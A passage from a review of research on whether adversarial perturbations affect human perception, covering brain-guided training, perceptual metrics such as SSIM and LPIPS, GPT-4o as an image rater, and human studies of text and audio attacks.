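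"Strong" is relative here, since the colour scale on the study's chart of correlations stops at ±0.4. A correlation of 0.4 explains 16% of the variance between models. If the 105 tests and 144 models were all independent, the largest correlation produced by chance would typically be a little over 0.2, so a correlation of 0.4 would be unlikely to be due to chance. But many of the models are related, which makes chance correlations larger.

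Hoak and colleagues also found that the most robust models had similar profiles across all the tests, while the profiles of vulnerable models varied more. They conclude that specific kinds of human-likeness lead to robustness. But a shared training method could produce the same pattern, because the collection includes adversarially trained models, and adversarial training could change both a model's robustness and its test scores.

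The study left out seven models with a built-in simulation of V1, the first visual area of the cortex, because AutoAttack could not run on them properly. Hoak and colleagues suspect that earlier studies overestimated how robust these models are. That may be right, but we can't tell from a failed run, and without them the study lacks some of the models most relevant to the question.

### Are robust models more human-like?

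Studies that start from robustness also disagree about whether more robust networks are more similar to the brain. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* compared many networks and found that adversarial robustness was the only measure of generalisation that predicted how well a network matched neural responses to naturalistic images. But *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) tested nine adversarially trained networks and found no improvement in their similarity to two higher visual areas in macaques.

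Adversarial training does seem to make the image-and-caption model CLIP match people more closely. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) reports that two adversarially trained versions matched human brain scans better than the standard model, and *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) found a better match with people's judgements of similarity.

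Reznik and colleagues also checked whether the more robust of their 17 networks agreed with people more often. Agreement did not correlate significantly with robust accuracy, ordinary accuracy or model size, with correlations ranging from −0.31 to 0.15. But with 17 networks, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be significant. The networks also all came from the top of a robustness leaderboard, and this narrow range of robustness makes a relationship harder to detect.

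Their finding is compatible with that of Gaziv and colleagues. Adversarial training controls a network's answers only close to its training images. It can give the network some of the features that people use without determining where the boundary between "lion" and "race car" lies in pictures far from any photograph. A perturbation may therefore add lion-like features that people recognise, even though people and the network disagree about when the picture becomes a lion.

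### Training on brain data

Correlations across existing models can't settle whether human-likeness causes robustness, because those models also differ in size, architecture and training data. A better test is to train otherwise similar networks with and without human data.

Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, did this with brain scans. They trained ResNet-18 networks to classify ImageNet photographs and, at the same time, to reproduce the response of a human visual area to each photograph. Because no one has been scanned while viewing all of ImageNet, a separate network, trained on real scans, predicted the responses. Seven networks each learned from a different area, from V1 to TO, which is much later in the visual pathway.

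All seven withstood PGD better than the control networks, and areas later in the pathway generally gave more protection. The order was the same under AutoAttack and three other attacks, and also on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs, though the gains there were smaller.

Results from three control networks are good evidence that the content of the brain data matters. One control learned from the outputs of an untrained predictor, and the other two learned from predicted brain responses to the wrong photographs. All three were about as vulnerable as a network trained without brain data, so neither the extra task nor brain-like noise explains the improvement.

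This result seems to conflict with what Hoak and colleagues found, which is that tests based on human brain scans were typically the most negatively correlated with robustness. But a model can match brain scans well for reasons unrelated to robustness, such as its size or training images. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the networks had the same architecture and classification task, and differed mainly in what they learned from the brain data.

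A follow-up experiment shows that even a nearly perfect correlation can mislead. People recognise objects mainly from moderately fine detail, at 28 to 56 light–dark cycles across the picture. Noise in this band, called the human channel, severely disrupts recognition, while noise outside it does much less harm. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked whether brain-guided networks are robust because they rely on the same band.

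They estimated a network's reliance on each band by measuring how much of a successful attack's energy fell within it. Among the brain-guided and control networks, those that relied more on the human channel tended to be more robust, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Reliance on very coarse detail, below 3.5 cycles, had a correlation of 0.87 with robustness.

They then trained new networks to rely on these bands without using brain data. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the structure outside the chosen band, so that only detail within it remained useful. This increased reliance on the human channel but made the networks less robust, and the stronger version reduced robustness more. Favouring both the human channel and coarse detail also reduced robustness.

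Favouring coarse detail without brain guidance helped a little. When training was closely matched, one network that did this shifted towards coarse detail about twice as far as the brain-guided networks but was no more robust than any of them. Another shifted up to four times as far and only equalled one of the better brain-guided networks. Reliance on coarse detail therefore seems to be mostly a side effect of whatever makes brain-guided networks robust. It may matter more when a network acquires it in another way, since scrambling images is a crude substitute for brain data.

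Other kinds of brain data have also helped. *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* describes a ResNet-18 that became more robust when researchers trained it to resemble activity in the visual cortex of mice. The useful information may therefore not be specifically human. *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* (2024) reports limited but consistent gains from using human EEG, which records electrical activity at the scalp.

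### Training on human judgements and development

Linsley and colleagues tested a method called the neural harmonizer, which trains a network to rely on the parts of a picture that people find important. In simplified form, it minimises

L = classification loss + λ · (distance between the network's importance map and people's)

The network's map shows how strongly each pixel affects its output, and λ sets the weight given to the human maps. A harmonized ResNet-50 tolerated perturbations averaging 14.7 on the study's scale, compared with 24.0 for an adversarially trained one, but the harmonized network was 14% more accurate on ImageNet. Harmonized networks also had the highest adversarial alignment. This is partly expected, because both the training and the score use ClickMe maps, although for different photographs. The higher tolerance is better evidence that the method helps, since the training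 did not directly optimize for it.

Researchers can also use human data to decide the order in which a network trains on different kinds of image. Babies see with blur, low contrast and little colour. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) used measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25 to adjust training images, making them gradually sharper as the network learned. At the strongest attack setting tested, this raised accuracy under PGD from 11% to 39%, and under the one-step fast gradient sign method from 17% to 40%. The network also classified images by shape rather than texture 83% of the time, compared with 34% for conventional training and about 96% for adults.

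When Lu and colleagues varied blur, contrast and colour separately, the gradual improvement in contrast contributed most to robustness. Adversarially trained networks did well against gradient attacks, but the developmental method did better against random noise and took less than a quarter of the computing time. Lu and colleagues count random noise as a black-box attack, which is generous because the noise is not optimised to fool the network. AutoAttack would be a stricter test of the robustness gains.

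Another method uses people's judgements of which objects are alike. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a range of models on such judgements with a method called AligNet. This raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by an average of 5.6 percentage points. The Decoder, a news site, reported gains of up to 9.5 points when the study appeared in *Nature*. The ImageNet-A images are difficult natural photographs, though the researchers call them adversarial examples, so these gains are weak evidence of resistance to a gradient attack.

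Training on human or brain data can therefore make networks more robust, but these experiments do not show whether attacks on the resulting networks affect people. Fooling a brain-guided network might take larger perturbations that still look like meaningless noise. Researchers could test this by applying the procedure of Gaziv and colleagues to a brain-guided network, a control trained on mismatched brain responses, and an adversarially trained network with the same robust accuracy as the brain-guided one. If perturbations from the brain-guided network changed more of people's answers than those from the adversarially trained network at the same budget, then training on brain data would have made the network more like human vision in a way that its robustness does not explain.

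## Using computed measures and AI raters in place of people

Each new attack or model needs new human judgments, which take time and money to collect. Most papers avoid this by using a computed measure, usually a norm or a perceptual metric (a score meant to predict how different two images look to people). A few researchers ask an AI model to rate the images instead. Both methods are cheap and fast, and an attack can optimise a computed measure directly. But they are useful only if their results are close to the judgments people would give.

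### What norms leave out

The common norms belong to one family:

‖x − x′‖ₚ = ( Σᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|ᵖ )^(1/p)

Setting p to 2 gives the ℓ2 norm. As p grows, the largest change dominates the sum, and the limit is the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ0 norm counts the changed pixels. Another common score, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), is a logarithm of the mean squared change, so it ranks changes to a given picture exactly as ℓ2 does.

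None of these measures depends on where the changes are. Scrambling the pixels of both images in the same way would leave every norm unchanged, although people could no longer recognise either picture. *Security of Facial Forensics Models Against Adversarial Attacks* collected 39,680 quality ratings from 775 people and concluded in 2019 that pixel error understates the harm done by changes concentrated in a small area.

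In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tested whether images that are close in Lp-norm also look alike. They divided 399 online participants among three versions of the same pictures: unaltered, altered to fool a network, and altered by a similar amount to mislead people as well. Each participant chose from ten labels.

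| Images | Size of change | Correct, unaltered | Correct, altered to fool the network | Correct, altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ0: 4–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The digits show the problem most clearly. One of the researchers redrew them by hand and changed slightly fewer pixels than the ordinary attack did, yet people's accuracy fell to 3%. The CIFAR-10 rows show that two changes of equal norm can affect people very differently. They do not show that changes within the standard budgets mislead people, because the budgets used were about three times the usual ℓ∞ limit and twelve times the usual ℓ2 limit.

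Two images can also look alike when the norm of the difference between them is large. Sharif and colleagues point to CIFAR-10 photographs of a dog and a horse, each slightly shifted and rotated. The pictures still looked much the same, but at least 3,010 of the 3,072 pixel values in each had changed, and the change had an ℓ2 norm of at least 15.8 and an ℓ∞ norm of at least 0.87. A small norm is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

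The choice of norm does make some difference. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, found a 7 and a 9 in MNIST that were only 3.21 apart in ℓ2 norm. Changing every pixel of the 7 by 0.3 produces a noisy copy that is 8.4 away, so the 7 is closer to the 9 than to its own copy. The ℓ∞ norm correctly places the copy closer, at 0.3, compared with 0.996 for the 9. But Tramèr and colleagues' altered digits show that an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 does not guarantee that the label stays the same.

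### Comparing local structure

The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares small patches of two images instead of single pixels. For patches x and y it is

SSIM(x, y) = [ (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) ] / [ (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂) ]

Here μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² its variance and σₓᵧ the covariance between the two patches. The constants C₁ and C₂, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for pixel values from 0 to 1, prevent division by numbers near zero. The first factor in each bracket compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. The program averages the result over all patches, and identical images score 1.

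Suppose a patch has an average brightness of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Raising every pixel by 0.1 leaves the pattern intact and gives an SSIM of 0.98. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives about 0.68. The two changes have the same ℓ2 norm, but most people would find the noise more disturbing, so SSIM is a better guide to human perception than the ℓ2 norm here.

The experiment by Sharif and colleagues gives some evidence of this advantage. For the CIFAR-10 images, they raised SSIM in the version meant to fool only the network and lowered it in the version meant to mislead people. At the same ℓ2 norm of 6, people's accuracy was 89% for the first version and 57% for the second.

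But SSIM compares patches at fixed positions, so small movements make its scores misleading. The slightly shifted and rotated horse scored only 0.36 against the original. Sharif and colleagues also found pictures of two different animals with an SSIM of 0.89, higher than the 0.77 between the first picture and a noisy copy of it.

### Comparing features inside a network

Learned perceptual image patch similarity, or LPIPS, compares the activity that two images produce inside a neural network:

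1. Run both images through the same trained network and record the activations at several layers.
2. At each position in a layer, rescale the list of channel activations to length 1.
3. Subtract one image's activations from the other's and multiply each channel's difference by a weight.
4. Square the differences, add them over the channels and average over the positions.
5. Add up the results for all layers.

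As a formula, with aₗ for the rescaled activations at layer l, wₗ for the channel weights, and Hₗ and Wₗ for the layer's height and width, this is

LPIPS(x, y) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σ over positions ‖ wₗ ⊙ (aₗ(x) − aₗ(y)) ‖²

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying channel by channel. Training adjusts the weights so that the distances fit people's judgements of which images look more alike. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), which introduced LPIPS, found that network features predicted such judgements much better than PSNR or SSIM. This held for several network designs, and even for networks trained without labels.

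LPIPS values can be compared only between studies that use the same version. Versions differ in the underlying network, which may be AlexNet or VGG, for example, and some researchers leave out the learned weights or take the square root of the total.

Later metrics include TOPIQ, a network trained on people's quality ratings that uses the content of a picture to determine which local distortions matter most. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (Severo, Theis and Ballé, 2023) introduces another, LASI, which uses no neural network or training data. LASI fits a new linear prediction of pixel values for each image and compares the solutions.

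### Why the same metric can look excellent or useless

Studies differ widely on how well these metrics match people's ratings. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) showed 18 people 360 attacked images in a laboratory, each beside its original. Participants rated the damage from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible"). The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.94 for SSIM and 0.97 for MAD, a metric that treats faint and obvious distortions differently.

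Fazlija and colleagues tested both metrics and 13 others on the images from the SCOOTER study. The table shows rank correlations across each attack's images. The number of ratings per image is calculated from the published totals.

| Attack | Ratings per image | Best of 15 metrics | Its correlation | TOPIQ's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | about 9 | TOPIQ | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| cAdv | about 3 | PieAPP | 0.17 | −0.06 |
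| NCF | about 2 | PSNR | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| DiffAttack | about 2 | TOPIQ | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| AdvPP | about 10 | TOPIQ | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| ACA | about 2 | TOPIQ | 0.14 | 0.14 |

TOPIQ did best overall but exceeded 0.3 on only one attack. SSIM had reached 0.94 in the laboratory but scored 0.07 on SemAdv, the lowest of the 15.

Part of the difference comes from the range of images. Fezza and colleagues deliberately chose attack settings that produced changes from invisible to severe, and almost any sensible metric can separate a faint change from a ruined picture. Images from a single attack at a single setting differ much less, so they are harder to rank, but ranking them is the more useful test for someone who wants to know which images would pass a human check.

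The two studies also measured different things. In the laboratory, people compared each image with its original, as the metrics do. SCOOTER's participants never saw the original, so even a large change, such as repainting a blue car red, might not look suspicious to them.

Noise in the human ratings lowers the SCOOTER correlations further. If r is the share of the variance in single ratings that comes from real differences between images, and each image has k ratings, the highest correlation a perfect metric could expect is roughly

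√( kr / (1 + (k − 1)r) )

If we assume r is 0.2, this ceiling is about 0.54 for NCF and 0.85 for AdvPP. Sparse data may therefore explain much of the low correlations for NCF. The AdvPP result is harder to explain this way, because each image had about ten ratings and the best metric still reached a correlation of only 0.10.

### Scores for whole sets of images

Papers on image generators often use scores that compare two collections of images rather than individual pairs. The best known, the Fréchet distance, treats the features of each collection as a bell-shaped cloud and compares the clouds' centres and spreads:

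FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2) )

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A low distance is supposed to mean that the attacked images look like the real ones. Fazlija and colleagues computed it with features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels. The next table lists the attacks from least to most visible. It includes ratings from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, on the same −2 to +2 scale that people used.

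| Attack | Gap in people's ratings | Successful images | Fréchet distance | GPT-4o's average rating | Images GPT-4o flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 1.11 | 241 | 1,865 | 0.50 | 29% |
| ACA | 1.87 | about 1,270 | 793 | −0.63 | 61% |
| SemAdv | 1.98 | about 420 | 1,329 | −0.91 | 89% |
| DiffAttack | 2.39 | about 1,340 | 696 | −1.51 | 89% |
| cAdv | 2.59 | about 910 | 548 | −1.41 | 90% |
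| NCF | 2.72 | about 2,740 | 147 | −1.50 | 95% |

The Fréchet distance ranks the attacks in almost exactly the reverse order of their visibility. It rates NCF, the most visible attack, as by far the best, and AdvPP, the least visible, as the worst. A combined ranking over eight computed scores also put NCF first.

However, the Fréchet distance may reflect the number of images more than their appearance. Small samples inflate it, and each attack contributed only the images that fooled the target network. Across the six attacks, the distance has a rank correlation of −0.83 with the number of images. The kernel distance, a related score whose usual estimate lacks this bias, ranked NCF third and had a rank correlation of only 0.2 with the gap in people's ratings. The near-perfect reversal is therefore probably exaggerated, but neither score would have helped choose the least visible attack. A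 fairer test would compute both scores on the same number of images from each attack, preferably altered versions of the same photographs.

### AI models as raters

GPT-4o did better than these scores. Fazlija and colleagues gave it instructions based on those for human participants and showed it one image at a time. It rated 96% of real photographs as real, and its ranking of the attacks was close to people's, with a correlation of 0.83. Rating a full set of 2,966 images would cost about $4.90, compared with $293 (£215) for the human study.

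The errors on AdvPP matter more than the overall ranking suggests. GPT-4o flagged only 29% of AdvPP's images and rated them 0.50 on average, on the "real" side of the scale, whereas people rated them −0.52. A researcher who relied on GPT-4o alone would have concluded that AdvPP usually passes for real. On these six attacks, only a verdict of "visible", not "looks real", was a good reason to skip the human study.

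GPT-4o is now several generations old, so a current model needs its own test. Higher accuracy at spotting attacks would not be enough to make it a good stand-in for people. A model that flagged every attacked image would predict human ratings poorly, because it would flag even those that no person could tell from a real photograph. AI raters might also be attacked themselves. Zhao and colleagues' attack makes chatbots misdescribe pictures, and a similar attack might cause a rater to judge an obviously altered image as genuine.

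### Attacks and defences within a perceptual limit

An attack can use a perceptual metric in place of a norm to limit its changes. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, searched for the image that raises the classifier's loss most while staying within an LPIPS distance ε of the original. Their stronger attack, LPA, turns the limit into a penalty and maximises

L(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

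Here L is a loss that is positive when the classifier scores a wrong category above the correct one, and d is the square root of an unweighted LPIPS. The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows steadily outside it. The attack adjusts λ until it finds a misclassified image within the limit.

They then used a faster version of LPA for adversarial training. On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet categories, they counted an image as correctly classified only if the network withstood all five other attacks they tried, which included noise, small distortions of shape and recolouring. Their network, which had trained on none of the five, scored 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for a network trained within an ℓ2 limit and 0.5% for one trained within an ℓ∞ limit. A perceptual limit covers many kinds of change at once, while a norm limit large enough to allow a slight shift also allows heavy noise. LPA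 itself still reduced the network's accuracy to 2.4%.

To check the metric, Laidlaw and colleagues collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs of images. Participants saw the original and the attacked image for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and said whether they were the same or different. People called only 4.1% of identical pairs different. The study covered seven attacks at three strengths each, and the average LPIPS distance for each combination correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a difference. AlexNet predicted people's answers best, but even an untrained network predicted them better than the ℓ2 norm did.

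This is good evidence that LPIPS can set comparable limits for different kinds of attack, which is how the researchers used it. It is much weaker evidence about single images, because each average covers roughly 130 pairs and differences between images largely cancel out. The averages can correlate highly even if LPIPS is often wrong about individual images.

A learned metric is also a neural network, so an attacker can use its gradients to search for images that it scores wrongly. Such an image might look badly damaged to people but have a small LPIPS distance from the original. Feather and colleagues' unrecognisable metamers show that this can happen with features from late layers. LPIPS also compares early layers, which makes it harder, but still possible, to fool in this way.

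The human study is somewhat reassuring, because two of the seven attacks were constrained by an LPIPS limit and still fitted the overall pattern. But those attacks were designed to fool a classifier. A harder test would be to search directly for images on which LPIPS and people disagree. Building the metric on an adversarially trained network may reduce the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that no metric can be perfect without solving the classification task itself.

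### Reporting distortion without claiming invisibility

Two recent studies use these scores more cautiously. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (*RAID*, 2025) released 216,000 images altered to fool detectors of AI-generated pictures. They report LPIPS and SSIM at each budget and state that low values are evidence of low measured distortion, not of imperceptibility. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, 2026) altered images to change a model's confidence without changing its answer. They compared the attack with two harmless edits, light JPEG compression and a two-pixel crop followed by resizing.

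| Change | Average LPIPS | Average SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression at 95% quality | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues' attack, 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Two-pixel crop and resize | 0.074 | 0.696 |
| *RAID*, 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| *RAID*, 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| *RAID*, 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Comparing the attack with familiar edits gives readers a sense of scale that an LPIPS of 0.067 alone does not. It also reveals quirks in the metrics. The tiny crop scores far worse than the attack on SSIM because it shifts the whole picture slightly, but the two score nearly the same on LPIPS. Neither metric shows which change people would notice first, since viewers may overlook a small shift but see faint noise on a clear sky. Khanmohammadi and colleagues accordingly call their perturbation small, acknowledge that it is visible on close inspection in a minority of images, and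 do not claim that it is invisible.

In *RAID*, the standard deviation of LPIPS at 8/255 is 0.07, almost as large as the average, so some images must be far more distorted than average.

### How to validate a stand-in

Khanmohammadi and colleagues also validated an AI rater well, though for a different task. They used an AI model to judge whether answers to questions about pictures were correct, and compared it with a person who labelled 300 of the answers without seeing the model's verdicts. The two agreed on 99% of them, with a κ of 0.98. More usefully, the model accepted none of the 147 answers that the person had marked wrong, which puts the true rate at which it accepts wrong answers below about 2% with 95% confidence. The model was given the reference answer, so its task was much easier than judging whether a picture looks altered.

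A researcher who wants to replace people in a study of attacked images could proceed as follows:

1. Decide which human answer the stand-in has to predict, such as visibility, suspicion or the label.
2. Collect human answers on a sample of the images that the stand-in will judge, including borderline cases, unaltered images and harmless edits such as compression and small crops. Several people should judge each image.
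3. Split the participants into two halves at random and correlate their average ratings across images. If the halves barely agree, the data are too noisy to show whether the stand-in works.
4. Choose the threshold for "visible" on one part of the data and test it on the rest. Leave out whole attacks as well as individual images, because a metric that works for recolouring may fail for diffusion models.
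5. Report the two kinds of error separately for each attack. For a claim of invisibility, the important figure is the share of images that people flag and the stand-in passes. If the stand-in passes none of 300 such images, the true share is probably below 1%.
6. Keep the score used for evaluation separate from the one the attack optimised, and search for images that the stand-in misjudges.
7. Repeat the check with a smaller human sample whenever the attack, budget, type of image or version of the AI rater changes.

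## Testing attacks on text and speech

A reader can see almost any change to a text, even the replacement of "film" with "films". Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) therefore argue in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that text has no counterpart to an indistinguishable change in an image. Exceptions include characters that a model receives but a reader's screen does not show, and *perturber* (2026), a service for altering test inputs, offers these. Because people can see ordinary edits, researchers test whether the text keeps its meaning, whether it reads naturally and whether readers suspect tampering. For sound, they can still test whether people detect the change, but the limit on how much an attack may alter the audio has to be based on human hearing.

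### Meaning, naturalness and suspicion

Morris and colleagues use a line of Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", to show that an edit can pass one of these tests and fail another. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" leaves a natural sentence with a different meaning. Changing "compare" to "compares" keeps the meaning but breaks the grammar. "Am I gonna compare thee" also keeps the meaning, but would make many readers suspicious. Even an edit that keeps the meaning can change the correct label, as replacing "why" with "wherefore" does when the task is to classify passages as modern or early modern English.

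The wording of the question matters too. People tend to call two passages "similar" if they share most of their words, even when the meaning has changed. Morris and colleagues therefore asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, and set 4 ("agree") as the pass mark.

Ten online workers judged each example from two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, so both failed. In a separate test with sentences from film reviews, people said a computer had altered 57% of TextFooler's sentences and 19% of the originals, which gives a d′ of about 1.07.

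### What happens when the limits follow human judgement

TextFooler accepts a replacement word only if computed similarity scores are high enough. Morris and colleagues collected human ratings at different scores and increased the required scores until people agreed, on average, that the meaning was preserved. They raised the minimum similarity between the old and new word from 0.5 to 0.9 and set the minimum for the whole passage at 0.98. They also rejected any edit in which a grammar checker found a new error.

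| Texts | Meaning kept, before | After | Attack success, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs (does one follow from the other?) | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs (the same task) | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

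The edits also became harder to spot. On the film reviews, people's accuracy at telling altered sentences from originals fell from 69.2% to 58.8% (guessing would give 50%).

Most of TextFooler's original success therefore depended on loose limits. The word limit caused most of the drop in the success rate, since removing it alone brought the rate back to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar check made little difference.

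Valid attacks may still exist for more than 5% to 15% of these texts, because a strict filter also rejects good edits. Morris and colleagues did not measure how many. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) measured this for a different filter, in which two AI models judged 529 edited reviews that crowd workers had already labelled. The models rejected 84% of the edits that had failed to change the opinion as intended, but also half of those that had succeeded. If the similarity limits reject as large a share of good edits, the true success rate could be considerably higher. Results under these limits also don't cover attacks that rephrase a whole sentence.

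### A survey of 378 readers

Most text-attack studies with human participants used ten or fewer. *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Graph-LLMs* (2025) still relied on three student raters. In a much larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy recruited 378 adults, 200 of them through Prolific, and compared nine word-replacement attacks on film and business reviews of up to 50 words.

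Each participant first read five altered and five unaltered reviews, one at a time, with no review appearing in both versions. For each one, they said whether it was positive or negative, whether it was grammatical, how clear it was, and whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. Those who suspected a computer then marked the words they thought it had changed. In later parts, participants learned how many words had changed. Finally, they saw altered reviews beside the originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well the changes preserved the meaning.

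| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected a computer | Meaning kept (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
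| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.7 |
| All nine | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |

An attack can do well in one column and poorly in another. BAE was among the least suspicious attacks, yet readers gave its reviews the original label only slightly more than half the time. Kuleshov's attack nearly always preserved the label but did poorly on meaning, since a review can stay negative while its complaints change.

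Dyrmishi and colleagues report that readers put 28% of altered reviews in the wrong class, but they also misclassified 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 points. The share of reviews affected depends on how the attacks changed them. If the attacks reversed the opinion in some reviews and left it clear in the rest, they reversed about 22%. If they instead made some reviews so garbled that readers had to guess, they garbled about 44%. A "cannot tell" option would have separated the two cases. Garbling probably explains at least some of the errors, since readers gave altered reviews a clarity rating of 2.60, against 3.44 for originals.

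The overall suspicion rates give a d′ of 1.05, almost the same as in the experiment by Morris and colleagues. Readers suspected 87% of the altered reviews they rated least clear but only 26% of those they rated clearest, not far above the 21% for originals. When told how many words had changed, readers found 52% of the changed words. Random guessing would have found roughly a quarter, judging by the published distribution of edit sizes.

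The 60% may overstate how suspicious a typical attack looks. Suspicion grew with the number of changed words, and the study deliberately included heavy edits. More than a quarter of the altered reviews that people judged alone had 35% to 40% of their words changed, while TextFooler changed 19% on average in a test by Morris and colleagues. FGA and IGA could change at most 20% of the words, which gave them an advantage in the table.

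The grammar results reported by Dyrmishi and colleagues are probably reversed. They report, with some surprise, that readers were less suspicious of reviews in which they saw errors, and that readers saw fewer errors in more heavily edited reviews, although a grammar checker found more. But the questionnaire asked whether the text *respected* grammar rules, so "yes" meant no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as an error, that would explain both results. It would also explain why the attacks with the most errors when people read the altered review alone tended to have the fewest new errors when people saw the original beside it. The conclusion that grammar does not affect suspicion is unreliable until someone checks the raw answers.

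### When the edit fools the model because the meaning changed

Edits that fool a text classifier are less likely to preserve the correct label than the average edit. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people tried to fool a sentiment classifier by swapping words. The original sentiment survived in 58% of the edits that fooled the classifier and 90% of those that did not. The classifier was therefore probably correct in some of the cases counted as successful attacks, because the sentiment had changed. The same scoring error occurs when an attack on an image changes the label a human would give it.

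Whole-passage rewrites by language models keep the meaning better. Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, asked 244 people whether invented personal stories and their rewrites followed realistically from a short summary of the event. The originals averaged 3.89 out of 5 and the two kinds of rewrite 3.83 and 3.85, and a Bayesian test favoured no difference. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, used the same check with 349 people. The language model's rewrites again did as well as the originals, while rewrites by human participants did worse, and the researchers discarded the 70 lowest-rated of 293. The check is lenient because a rewrite can add or drop many details and still fit a three-sentence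 summary.

Kleinberg and colleagues also found that attacks did not carry over between a model and people. Another 302 participants rated how detailed the true and invented stories were, since true ones tend to contain more detail. When the invented stories were rewritten to fool a simple word-based classifier, its accuracy fell to 51%, but participants still rated the true stories as more detailed, by 0.36 standard deviations. When the stories were rewritten to fool people, the difference in ratings vanished (−0.04), but the classifier's accuracy was 63%, about the same as on unaltered stories.

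Whether a story is true depends on what happened, and people who judge truthfulness directly do little better than chance, so human labels cannot serve as the standard of correctness here. The researchers know which stories are true only because one group of writers recalled real events and another group imagined them.

### Hiding noise under louder sounds

In audio, a limit on the largest change to the waveform is a poor guide to what people hear. A faint hiss is obvious in a pause and inaudible under a loud vowel. This effect is called masking: a loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies. Researchers can calculate a masking threshold θ for each short stretch of a recording and each frequency, and require

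P(t, k) ≤ θ(t, k)

where P is the level of the added noise at time t and frequency k. The threshold takes the place of ε, but it rises and falls with the recording.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested this approach on 80 online listeners, three of whom they excluded. Each listener wore headphones, could replay the clips and did one of three tasks. They compared the approach with an earlier attack that limited only the largest change to the waveform.

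| Task | Unaltered clips | Masked noise | Earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clip: is there any background noise? | 19% said yes | 23% | 66% |
| Two clips: which sounds more natural? | – | 66% chose the original | 82% |
| Two clips: are they identical? | 15% said no | 24% | 76% |

Masking clearly helped, lowering d′ for a single clip from 1.29 to 0.14. But the 66% in the second row corresponds to a d′ of 0.58, so people could often hear the masked noise when they could compare the clip with the original. The word "imperceptible" in the title is fair only for listeners who hear one clip, and even for them Qin and colleagues report only a non-significant difference rather than an equivalence test.

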